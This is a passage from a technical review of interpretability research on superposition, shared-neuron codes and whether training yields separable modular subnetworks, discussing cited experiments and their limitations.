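The same paper applies its three levels to pretrained image and language models, using a different test. Saha and colleagues repainted photographs in the styles of different paintings. They trained a content subspace to place pictures of the same scene close together, and a style subspace to do the same for pictures in the same style. They then found each new picture's 99 nearest neighbours in both subspaces. In the image model Swin-Base, neighbours in the style subspace shared the picture's style 16.1 times as often as neighbours in the content subspace did. This ratio was 7.2 with a rotation and 1.1 with a reordering of neurons. For content, the three ratios were 5.3, 2.6 and 1.0. Language models gave a similar ordering for grammar and meaning.

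This test, known as retrieval, measures which information dominates the distances in a subspace, but it doesn't show that the other information is missing. Suppose a subspace has two coordinates, one for style and one for content divided by 1,000. Nearest neighbours would match almost entirely on style, but a linear readout could still recover the content perfectly. A linear map can shrink content this way, and some of the maps in a related experiment stretched one direction about 10,000 times as much as another. Rotations can't stretch or shrink any direction, so the orthogonal results are more trustworthy even though their ratios are smaller.

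According to the abstract, these image and language functions dissociate under ablation, but the evidence for them comes from retrieval. Saha and colleagues acknowledge the gap and suggest removing the content subspace to see whether a model gets worse at recognising objects but still judges textures well. Until someone does this, the results show where the models hold information about content and style, but don't show that the models use the two kinds of information separately.

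### Computing every pairwise AND

So far the shared neurons have only stored features. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) proved that a network can also compute more functions than it has neurons. Researchers call this computation in superposition. The paper's main example is a network that computes the AND of every pair of m yes-or-no inputs, of which only a few are on at once. The obvious method gives each pair its own neuron, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), which takes 4,950 neurons for 100 inputs.

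Their construction connects each neuron to a random subset of the inputs, with weights of 1 and a bias of −1, so a neuron is active if at least two of its inputs are on. The next layer reads the AND of two inputs by averaging all the neurons connected to both.

For example, take 100 inputs and 1,000 neurons, and let each neuron connect to each input with a probability of 10%. Any two inputs then share about ten neurons. If three inputs are on, the average readings are:

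| State of the pair | Average reading |
|---|---|
| Both on | 1.1 |
| One on | 0.2 |
| Neither on | 0.03 |

The readings aren't exactly 1 or 0 because other active inputs sometimes belong to the same subsets. A pair with exactly ten shared neurons and only one input on would have a reading above ½ about 1% of the time. There are 291 pairs with only one input on, so a few readings would usually indicate, wrongly, that both inputs are on. More neurons per pair would average out more of this noise.

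Hänni and colleagues prove that, for ordinary inputs, the number of neurons the method needs grows only as a power of log m. If the inputs are in superposition, their theorem gives a number that grows roughly as √m, while the abstract gives m^(2/3). Both versions need far fewer neurons than the obvious method, which uses one per pair of inputs, or about m²/2, but only when m is large. The proof sketch for ordinary inputs uses about (log m)⁸/ε² neurons, where ε is the largest allowed error in a reading. With natural logarithms and a constant of 1, that is about 20 million neurons for 100 inputs and ε = 0.1. At that ε, the formula gives fewer neurons than the obvious method only above about 400,000 inputs. The theorem therefore shows what is possible in very large networks, and claims about small ones need separate evidence.

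The error ε must also be below ¼ for the result to be meaningful, because a linear readout of the raw inputs already approximates AND to within ¼ without using any neurons.

Another theorem in the paper shows that a sufficiently wide layer with random weights also allows a linear readout of every pairwise AND, to within ε. Reading "a and b" accurately from a wide layer is therefore not evidence that training put a detector there.

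### The network with 100 functions and 50 neurons

In 2025, Braun and colleagues seemed to have trained a network that computed more functions than it had neurons. To test their parameter decomposition, they trained 50 ReLU neurons to compute the ReLU of each of 100 sparse inputs. Computing 50 of these functions perfectly and ignoring the other 50 would give an average loss of 0.0833 per input. Their network had a lower loss and handled all 100 inputs about equally well.

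Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2025), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the gain to a side effect of the design. The network placed its 100 inputs along random directions in a space of 1,000 dimensions, and a residual connection carried them past the neurons to the output. Random directions aren't exactly perpendicular, so a little of each input leaked into the other outputs. The neurons had to correct for this leak, which changed their target from ReLU(x) to

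ReLU(x) + Mx

where the mixing matrix M describes the correction. Fifty neurons can reduce the error on Mx by handling its strongest directions, without computing more than 50 separate ReLUs.

When Bhagat and colleagues set the mixing matrix M to zero, the network no longer beat the naive loss of 0.0833 on sparse inputs. When M was random, the loss fell as its entries grew, up to a point. A network trained with M immediately returned to the naive loss when training continued without it, so M hadn't just helped training find a better solution. The neurons mostly read from and wrote to the 50 or so directions in which M was strongest.

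This is strong evidence against the original interpretation, but it doesn't fully explain the network. A hand-built solution derived from M alone beat 0.0833 but didn't match the trained network. The 0.0833 baseline is also exact only for targets without the mixing term, and some of the networks had targets that included it.

### A different loss

In *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) then removed the residual connection, which sets M to zero, and trained the network on the fourth power of each error instead of the square. Heimersheim had also worked on the critique.

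The fourth power penalises large errors more heavily than the square does. Suppose a network can either get one feature right and miss another by 1, or share neurons between them and miss both by 0.8. The squared errors add up to 1 in the first case and 1.28 in the second, so squared loss is lower when the network gets only one feature right. The fourth powers add up to 1 and about 0.82, so fourth-power loss is lower when the features share neurons.

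The trained networks behaved the same way. Under squared loss, a network learned 50 functions and ignored the rest. Under fourth-power loss, it learned all 100 about equally well, and its loss was about 1/26 that of the best solution tried without superposition. Exponents of 2.5, 3, 6 and 8 also spread the error evenly. So in networks with the same architecture and inputs, whether a feature had its own neuron depended on the loss.

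Each input has large positive weights, averaging 0.34, to a set of five to seven neurons called its codeword. Its weights to the other neurons average −0.02. Between 10 and 12 codewords share each neuron. The output weights approximately reverse the input weights, so each output reads mainly from the neurons in its own codeword.

To check that the codeword identifies the input, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim took the activity that one input produced and moved it to the neurons of another input's codeword. In every pair with codewords of the same length, the second input's output was then the largest. They also rebuilt the network from its codewords and three numbers: a weight for neurons in the codeword, a weight for neurons outside it and a scale for the output. The rebuilt network had 1.13 times the loss of the original. A network with hand-designed codewords had 1.12 times the loss,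 so the particular codewords learned in training don't seem to matter much.

This is the better example of computation in superposition, but the "likely" in the title is warranted. The exact sizes of the weights are not yet fully explained, and for a version with 1,000 inputs and 500 neurons, they checked only that the error was evenly spread, not that the network used codewords. The labels also included the 100 functions, so the network shows that training can pack functions into shared neurons when the labels specify them, but not that features absent from the labels share neurons in the same way.

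### Codes for unrequested features

Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025), in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, come closer to the unrequested case. They trained networks with one hidden layer on logical formulas such as

(x₃ and x₆) or (x₂ and x₄) or (x₇ and x₉)

The label gives only the value of the whole formula, not the values of its individual ANDs. They found what they call feature channel coding in the trained networks. Each AND has a code, which is a set of neurons that each compute that AND on their own, for example as ReLU(x₃ + x₆ − 1). Different ANDs have different codes, but the codes share neurons, so a single neuron may respond to several unrelated pairs of inputs.

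Adler and colleagues found the codes from the signs of the weights, without recording activity or training a probe or mask, so a trained search could not have built the detector. Someone who looks through enough weights will still find some patterns by chance, so they counted the patterns and found far more than random weights would produce. The patterns also formed gradually during training. As the formulas got longer, accuracy eventually broke down, which they attribute to a limit on how many codes fit into a layer without too much overlap. Their evidence comes mainly from small networks with one hidden layer, so it is unclear whether deeper networks use such codes.

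A similar code appears in a network that has to recognise which items are present. Gibson (2026), in *neural networks learn bloom filters*, gave a small network a weighted sum of several tokens and trained it to assign equal probability to each of those tokens and none to the others. The network learned a sparse code for every token and behaved much like a Bloom filter, which is a compact way of recording a set. The filter assigns each item a few positions in a list of bits, turns them on when the item is added, and reports an item as present if all its positions are on.

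A Bloom filter never misses an item, but it can report one that isn't there. If item A uses positions 1 and 2, B uses 3 and 4, and C uses 2 and 3, then adding A and B also turns on both of C's positions, so the filter reports C as present. Gibson found that the trained network made this kind of mistake, though rarely, assigning high probability to an absent token when the codes of the present tokens covered that token's code. A tester who presented one feature at a time would never see these errors. Gibson calls the explanation of the network incomplete and says there is no evidence that large language models use Bloom filters.

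### A circuit that uses every neuron

All these codes leave most neurons out of any one computation, but Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, found a network that doesn't. It was trained to compute the AND of every pair of 100 inputs, usually with 1,000 hidden neurons and exactly three inputs on at a time. Each pair had its own output, and the loss gave equal total weight to pairs with both inputs on, pairs with one on and pairs with neither on, so the network couldn't do well by always outputting "no".

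Every neuron ended up with a substantial weight from every input. The weights took roughly two values, which Newgas illustrates with 0.1 for about three quarters of the inputs and −0.25 for the rest, in no apparent order. For any pair, the neurons therefore fall into four classes. In class A both inputs have the positive weight, in class C both have the negative one, and in classes B1 and B2 only the first or only the second input has the positive weight. With a bias of 0.05 and the other inputs off, their activities are:

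| Class | Neither input on | Only the first on | Only the second on | Both on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| B1 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| B2 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| C | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Four times (A − B1 − B2 + C) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The combination in the last row computes AND, though no single class does. Other active inputs add noise, which the output reduces by averaging over many neurons in each class. For every pair, each neuron belongs to one of the four classes, so every neuron contributes to all 4,950 outputs. The network used this dense solution even when it had enough neurons to give each pair its own.

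Newgas estimates that the variance of a reading is proportional to s²/d in the dense circuit and to s/(√d·log² m) in the sparse construction of Hänni and colleagues, where s is the number of active inputs and d the number of neurons. The dense circuit should therefore be more accurate in wide layers with few active inputs. This comparison doesn't quite fit the trained networks, however, because with 100 inputs and 1,000 neurons, the formula for the sparse construction would connect each neuron to about 67% of the inputs, too many for the circuit to be called sparse. Newgas also points to weight decay, which favours spreading a computation over many small weights.

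The dense solution needs sparse inputs. When ten or more of the 100 inputs were on, some networks learned an output close to 0.4 times the sum of the two inputs, which doesn't compute AND.

Newgas also froze the first layer at random values and trained only the readout. The readout followed a similar pattern, and the two-valued weights lowered the loss by only a constant factor. As with the theorem about random layers, most of the ability to read AND came from having many varied neurons. Combining the same four classes differently gives XOR, so it makes little sense to ask which function of the two inputs the hidden layer computes by itself.

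### What remains of a subnetwork

A group of shared neurons can pass the isolation and removal tests if the code is sparse. In the example with 1,000 neurons, each pair of inputs has about ten neurons, and each of those neurons serves about 45 pairs. Running the ten alone gives the same reading for their pair, so the group is self-sufficient. Removing them sets that reading to zero. A pair that shares one input with the first loses about one of its own ten neurons, and a pair that shares neither usually loses none, so the group is also nearly separable.

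Removing a codeword does more damage to other functions in a smaller layer. In the network with 50 neurons and 100 functions, it would take away five or six neurons, each of which belongs to about ten other codewords. If those codewords rarely overlap in more than one neuron, about half of the other functions would each lose nearly a fifth of their neurons. A tester who measured the damage to only one other function might pick one from the unaffected half and report that the removal left the other functions intact.

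In the dense circuit, the tester can't isolate a function by removing a smaller group of neurons, so they have to remove directions instead. The 4,950 readout directions can't all be perpendicular because they share 1,000 dimensions. If they have equal length, the root-mean-square cosine between two of them is at least 0.028. At best, removing one direction would therefore typically shift the other readings by around 0.03 when its pair is present, which is easy to miss. But removing 1,000 independent directions would erase all of the layer's activity, including the other 3,950 functions. The tester should state how many functions the test removes at once, since each function can be separable on its own even when a large set of them is not.

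Sharing also changes how to interpret the search controls. A neuron in the construction of Hänni and colleagues is the same kind of counting unit that a mask could turn into a detector for any pair of its inputs. In the masking case, equal success with an arbitrary pair suggested that the search had created the detector. But in a network that computes every pair, we should expect equal success. The two cases differ in whether the network's own outgoing weights combine the neurons in the way the claim requires, so if the neurons are shared, the part should include those weights.

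Independent training is even less plausible here than for separate neurons that share an output. A neuron in 11 codewords has one output value and at most one bias for all 11 functions, and its weights change in response to errors on all of them.

Running a part alone removes the interference from other features, so a detector that works in isolation may give false alarms in the intact network. The tester should therefore also measure the detector's recall and false-alarm rate with the whole network running, on inputs that contain as many features at once as its usual inputs do.

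## Whether ordinary training favours separate parts

When a test identifies part of a network as separate, the chance that it is right depends on how common separate parts are. Suppose the test accepts 90% of the candidates that are separate parts and 10% of those that aren't. A candidate that passes then has a 90% chance of being a separate part if half of all candidates are, but only a 32% chance if one in twenty is. Testers therefore need a rough idea of how often training produces separate parts.

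A small example shows why training might not favour them. Suppose a layer has to pass two features, u and v, to two outputs, and each feature is 0 or 1. The separate version has one neuron for u and one for v. The mixed version has the neurons (u + v)/√2 and (u − v + 1)/√2, and the output layer combines them to recover u and v exactly. (The added 1 keeps the second neuron from going negative, so a ReLU doesn't change it.)

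| Cost, leaving out biases | Separate | Mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Error on the task | 0 | 0 |
| Sum of squared weights | 4 | 4 |
| Number of non-zero weights | 4 | 8 |
| Squared outgoing weights × squared activity, averaged over inputs | 1 | 1.5 |

Ordinary training with weight decay minimises the quantities in the first two rows, which are the same for both versions. There are also far more ways to mix two features than to keep them apart, so a network that starts from random weights will usually end up mixing them to some degree. The penalties in the last two rows favour separation, but only if training includes them in some form.

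### Clusters in the weights

Filan and colleagues (2020), in *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular*, looked for separation in the weights alone. They treated a network as a graph in which neurons are points and the absolute value of each weight is the strength of a connection. An algorithm then divided the neurons into four clusters with strong connections inside and weak ones between them. To score the division, they used

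n-cut = Σ W(Xᵢ, rest) / vol(Xᵢ)

where W(Xᵢ, rest) is the total strength of the connections that leave cluster Xᵢ, and vol(Xᵢ) adds up the connection strengths of every neuron in it. With four clusters, a quarter of the n-cut is the average share of a cluster's connection strength that leads outside.

They trained small image classifiers and pruned 90% of the weights. For comparison, they shuffled the weights within each layer 320 times and clustered each shuffled network too. The table gives the share of connection strength that leaves a cluster, and how many of ten networks had a lower n-cut than all of their own shuffled versions.

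| Images | Dropout | Trained | Shuffled | Networks below all shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | No | 50% | 51% | 7 |
| Handwritten digits | Yes | 46% | 51% | 10 |
| Clothing | No | 47% | 50% | 10 |
| Clothing | Yes | 43% | 50% | 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | No | 52% | 50% | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Yes | 46% | 50% | 9 |

The effect is real in most of these settings but small. Even in the best case, 43% of a cluster's connection strength leads outside, and Filan and colleagues themselves describe the networks as rather monolithic in absolute terms. Five of the ten CIFAR-10 networks without dropout were less clustered than every one of their shuffles. (Two later papers from 2021 supersede this one.)

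Weights can also be clustered without the clusters having separate functions. In one control, ten networks memorised random labels for 3,000 images of random noise. The images contained no meaningful features, but after pruning, all ten networks were significantly clustered, with the same average n-cut as the clothing classifiers trained without dropout. Before pruning, they were no more clustered than networks with random initial weights.

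The score can also change while the network's function stays the same. In the eight-input network from the first section, if one cluster contains a, b and h1 and the other contains c, h2 and the output, the n-cut is 1/5 + 1/7, or about 0.34. Multiplying h1's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its output weight by 10 leaves the network's output unchanged on every input but lowers the n-cut to about 0.02.

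Newer results on networks trained without pruning also give little evidence of separate parts. In *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) clustered the neurons on either side of a layer in a trained CIFAR-10 network and measured the share of squared weights that connected neurons in the same cluster. With two clusters, the share was about 60%, compared with 50% for a random division. The share was lower with more clusters, and a small Pythia language model gave similar results. They conclude that ordinary training leaves the clusters too entangled to study separately.

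### Forty-six tasks in six language models

The best evidence for spontaneous separation comes from much larger networks and concerns what neurons do rather than how they connect. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, studied six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. They chose 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. Neuroscientists associate each of these four domains with a different network in the human brain.

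Each task consists of pairs of similar questions with different answers, such as "132 − 129 =" and "130 − 129 =". Each MLP neuron's contribution to the answer was estimated by multiplying the difference in its activity between the two questions by the gradient of the model's preference for the right answer. The top 0.1% of neurons were kept for each task, between 1,311 and 2,523 depending on the model.

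The overlap between two tasks' sets of top neurons, as a share of the neurons in either set, averaged 12.9% within a domain and 3.0% across domains. This means that two tasks share about 23% of their top neurons if they are in the same domain and about 6% if they are in different domains, compared with about 0.1% for random sets. The domains are far from completely separate, and no single set of neurons is used across a whole domain.

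The removal test replaced the activity of the top neurons for one task while the model did another. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks were in the same domain and 2.5 points when they were not. This difference was significant in all six models. A breakdown by model gives slightly different averages, 23.5 and 2.7, perhaps because not every model did every task.

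The effect differs widely between domains. Within-domain accuracy fell by 32.0 points for formal reasoning, 20.4 for language, 16.0 for physical reasoning and 7.9 for social reasoning, though the result for social reasoning was not statistically significant. Formal reasoning has the most weight in the average because it has 20 of the 46 tasks, and so 380 of the 580 ordered pairs within a domain. If the four domains count equally, the average falls to 19.1 points.

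The choice of replacement activity matters even more. Han and colleagues gave each neuron the activity it would have had on the alternative question, which pushes the model towards the wrong answer. In one model, Qwen2.5-32B, they also tried replacing the activity with its mean or with zero. The table shows the drop in percentage points, first within the domain and then on other domains.

| Neurons removed | Alternative question | Mean | Zero |
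|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 / 0.4 | 6.2 / 0.6 | 8.5 / 0.7 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 / 2.7 | 8.0 / 0.6 | 6.2 / 0.7 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 / 3.6 | 1.8 / 0.6 | 3.7 / 0.6 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 / 1.5 | 1.9 / 0.6 | 1.5 / 0.6 |

The pattern remains, but the damage is much smaller. The model uses the information in these neurons mainly within one domain, and it can do most of the task without them. Replacing a larger part does more damage, and the damage is less specific to one domain. Replacing the top 5% of neurons in the same model with values from the alternative question lowered accuracy by 43.0 points within a domain and 16.6 across domains.

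Tasks in the same domain might share neurons because they need the same reasoning or because they look alike. Seven of the nine physical tasks, for example, use the same template with two worked examples. Han and colleagues tested several measures of similarity between prompts, and none recovered the four domains as well as neuron overlap did. When they controlled for similarity, tasks in the same domain still shared more neurons than tasks in different domains. The strictest measure reduced the estimated effect of domain to 0.14 standard deviations per unit, compared with 0.38 to 0.47 for the others. These checks compare the questions but not the kind of answer, so some "formal reasoning" neurons may just help the model produce numbers.

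They also ran the overlap analysis on GPT-2, a much smaller model that can do the language tasks but fails at the others. Language was separate from the rest, but the three kinds of reasoning showed little separation from one another. They take this as evidence that the separation depends on being able to do the tasks. The result makes it less likely that the method finds four domains in any model, but GPT-2 also differs in size, age and training data. Checkpoints from a single model would be a better control, because they would show whether the separation appears at the same time as the abilities.

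The study is good evidence that large models trained in the usual way keep broad kinds of task partly separate. It is much weaker evidence about single features. The experiments tested separability but not self-sufficiency, because they did not run the selected neurons alone. Also, a domain such as physical reasoning has no indicator function that a part could match.

### Tasks with a known structure

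Nobody knows in advance the correct way to divide the work in a language model. Small artificial tasks avoid this problem. In *Neural Sculpting*, Patil, Michael and Dovrolis (2023) trained networks on logical functions whose parts they had designed.

In one task, outputs 1 and 2 depended only on inputs 1 and 2, and outputs 3 and 4 only on inputs 3 and 4. The strength of the connection from an input to an output was measured by multiplying the absolute weights along each path between them and adding up the products. Networks with one hidden layer had significantly weaker connections between unrelated inputs and outputs. Networks with two or three hidden layers did not, at any of the three widths tested, even though they computed the function perfectly.

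In another task, 16 outputs could all share a calculation that needed only three units in the first hidden layer and two in the second. A network of exactly that size learned the task, but wider networks spread the calculation over nearly all their units.

So ordinary training did not reproduce the structure of the task in the weights. But the measure ignores signs, and paths with opposite signs can cancel. The deeper networks gave the right answers, so the unrelated inputs had no net effect on those answers. Such a network might still keep the two functions in separate subspaces, as the previous section described.

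Dividing the network by hand doesn't guarantee separation either. In *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, Béna and Goodman (2025) built networks from two modules of 25 neurons, with dense connections inside each module and fewer between them. Each module saw its own handwritten digit. The network had to report one of the digits if both were odd or both even, and the other digit otherwise. A module could therefore recognise its own digit and send the other module a single bit indicating whether that digit was odd or even.

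They varied p, the fraction of possible connections between the modules, which determines a standard measure of structural modularity:

Q = (1 − p) / (2(1 + p))

Q is 0 when every connection is present and approaches ½ as the connections between modules disappear. Even above Q = 0.4, which researchers would usually consider very modular, the modules specialised only weakly. At Q = 0.4, about 69 of the 625 possible connections remain in each direction, far more than are needed to send one bit. An earlier paper, *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization* (Béna and Goodman, 2021), used modules of 100 neurons, and two of its three measures of specialisation began to rise only when Q exceeded 0.49, with fewer than 1% of the connections between modules left.

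Béna and Goodman's later experiments mainly measured how well a probe could read each digit from each module. A module may carry the other module's digit because it computed that digit or because it received the answer, so the result is weaker evidence against separate parts than it first appears. When they measured specialisation at each time step, it dropped as soon as modules with many connections started to communicate. This suggests that each module first processed its own digit and then shared the result. Probing only the final state would miss this earlier separation.

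In the same experiments, specialisation was stronger when the modules had few neurons or few connections between them, and when each received only its own digit. If both modules received both digits, they specialised mainly when neither module was large enough to recognise both digits. Specialisation was weaker when the two digits were often the same, because one digit then predicted the other.

Differences in inputs and outputs help to reconcile the results. Grammar and arithmetic usually involve different words and different answers, so a language model can easily treat them separately. Csordás and colleagues likewise found that different inputs and outputs led networks to use separate weights, even for the same operation. When two properties of one picture, such as "inside" and "touching", contribute to a single answer, they share both input and output, so a tester should expect a separate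 part less often.

### What pushes functions apart

The small example at the start of this section suggests a way to change whether training favours separate parts. In *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025) trained networks with three hidden layers of 32 units to compute four unrelated functions, each with its own input and output. During training, they added random noise to each unit's activity h, with a variance proportional to |h|^α.

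With α = 0 the noise is the same for every unit, and the network mixed the four functions. With α = 1 or 2, more active units are noisier, and the connections separated into four groups. In a network with one hidden layer, the noise adds this amount to the average squared error:

σ² Σ W² |h|^α

Here W is an outgoing weight, h is the activity of the unit it comes from, and σ sets the strength of the noise. When α is 0, the activity drops out and only the squared weights remain. This is ordinary weight decay, which neither favours nor penalises mixing. When α is 2, the sum is the quantity in the last row of the table, which is 50% higher for the mixed version.

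The mixed version's extra penalty comes from the ReLU. It has to add 1 to keep its second neuron from going negative, which makes that neuron more active. In a linear network it could drop the added 1, and both versions would have the same penalty. Consistent with this, multiplicative noise (α = 2) did not separate the functions in a linear network.

Qian and colleagues then removed the noise and added the penalty to the loss directly, and the same four groups formed. Stronger noise had separated the functions more clearly but made the network less accurate. With the penalty, the number of examples needed for separation grew exponentially with the number of functions, because the network has to learn that each output doesn't depend on the other inputs. If each input needs five distinct values, two inputs have 25 combinations, four have 625 and eight have 390,625.

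Dropout has a similar effect. Setting a unit to zero with probability p is equivalent to adding noise with variance ph², so dropout also penalises active units with large outgoing weights. Qian and colleagues found that a dropout rate of 5% was enough to encourage separate groups. This may explain why dropout made Filan and colleagues' image classifiers more clustered, and why classifiers trained with dropout lost more accuracy on a class in Csordás and colleagues' removal tests. The effect of ordinary training on separation therefore depends on the procedure used.

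Limiting the number of connections is another way to discourage mixing, since the mixed version in the table needs twice as many weights. When Patil and colleagues repeatedly removed the smallest weights and retrained, the unrelated inputs and outputs were no longer connected. To recover the shared calculation as well, they first had to remove whole units, which left too few units for the network to spread the calculation across.

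Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025) penalised connections between distant neurons in a reinforcement-learning agent, a network that learns from rewards. In a simple grid world, the agent developed two modules, one for movement along each axis. They confirmed the modules' roles by changing the weights directly.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025), Gao and colleagues trained small language models, forcing most of the weights to be zero throughout training. For simple programming tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark, they found circuits about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar loss. They tested these circuits by both isolation and removal. Small circuits are easier to check by hand, but a circuit that one task needs may also be used for other tasks.

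The most direct approach is to reward separation. Golechha and colleagues divided the neurons into equal blocks before training and added a term to the loss that favours weights inside a block and discourages weights between blocks. In a CIFAR-10 network with four blocks, individual blocks came to specialise in particular classes. One block could recognise deer on its own, and the network could not recognise them without it. An ordinary network needed circuits with about 61% more parameters on average. They also fine-tuned GPT-2 in this way. No single block was enough to give the right prediction in about 1% of the test cases, compared with about 30% in a version without the loss term.

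### Choosing the location in advance

In all these methods, training determines which function goes where. Gradient routing, introduced by Cloud and colleagues in 2024, lets the designer choose. During backpropagation, a mask that depends on the training example blocks the gradient to some of the weights. If only pictures of touching shapes may update a certain group of neurons, whatever the network learns from those pictures tends to end up in that group. The designer can then remove an ability by deleting the part set aside for it. Golechha and colleagues contrast gradient routing with their own method because gradient routing hard-codes what each part specialises in.

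In the eight-input network from the first section, h1 was already a perfect detector for "a and b", but an error about c changed its weights. Routing can prevent this. Suppose a mask lets h1 learn only from the four inputs where c is 0. On those inputs h2 is also 0, so the error depends only on h1. That error is already zero, so h1's weights don't change. h1 is now "on its own" in the sense of being independently trained, which parts with a shared output usually are not. But it is no longer unassigned, because the designer chose which weights would carry the function.

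### Whether such a part still forms on its own

The methods differ in how much the designer decides.

| Method | What the designer fixes | What training decides |
|---|---|---|
| Noise, dropout or pruning | The cost of mixing | Number, location and function of the parts |
| Reward for separate blocks | The boundaries of the parts | Which function each block has |
| Modules with separate inputs | The boundaries and what each module sees | How much each module learns about the other's input |
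| Gradient routing | The location and the examples that train it | How the part does its job |

If a detector forms under noise or pruning, the designer still hasn't asked for it or assigned it to a part of the network. Noise and pruning contain no information about touching shapes, and they would be the same if the task were about colours. It would be odd to exclude such a detector because the designer influenced training, since the choice of ReLU, weight decay and network size also influences training.

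The same is true of a detector that forms inside one of the blocks that Golechha and colleagues trained. But the loss rewarded blocks that interact little, so their separation is not evidence about what networks do by default. It is still informative to see which functions ended up in different blocks.

Gradient routing goes further, because the designer has to know which pictures contain touching shapes in order to route them. The feature's label then affects training through the mask, even if it never appears in the loss. The designer has therefore assigned the part that forms, so it would be misleading to call it unrequested.

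Anyone who claims that a network developed a separate part should state which pressures were present during training. "This network developed a separate contact detector" and "this network developed one when training penalised active connections" are both testable, but only the first is about ordinary training. If training included such a penalty, a control network trained on another task needs the same one.

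### From these networks to ordinary ones

A penalty may make an existing computation easier to see, or it may lead the network to solve the task in another way. The separated network is evidence of how an ordinary one works only in the first case.

Golechha and colleagues have some evidence for the first case. They trained a small transformer on modular addition with the reward for separate blocks. Its embeddings contained a pattern of frequencies very similar to the one earlier researchers had found in an ordinary network, which suggests that both networks used the same Fourier method. But the comparison covers only the embeddings, and modular addition is a single task with one well-known solution. Gao and colleagues also report preliminary success in using sparse models to explain existing dense ones.

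Results from pruned networks call for more caution. Patil and colleagues retrained the network after every round of pruning, so the final structure may have formed during retraining. Limits on size and connections can also rule out the solution that a larger network would have found. In the shared-calculation task, the wide networks could work without reusing the small set of units, and they did not reuse it.

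To check whether a result carries over to ordinary networks, a tester can use the separated network to form hypotheses. If the separated network contains a contact detector, the tester can look for a direction in an ordinary network that responds to the same pictures, then run the swap test on new pictures. This search is fairer than one for an arbitrary detector, because the separated network's responses already show how the detector should behave in borderline cases.

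Another useful test is to train the separated network further without the penalty. If the parts mix again, the penalty was keeping them separate. If they don't, ordinary training can at least preserve the separation, although it may rarely produce it from a random start.
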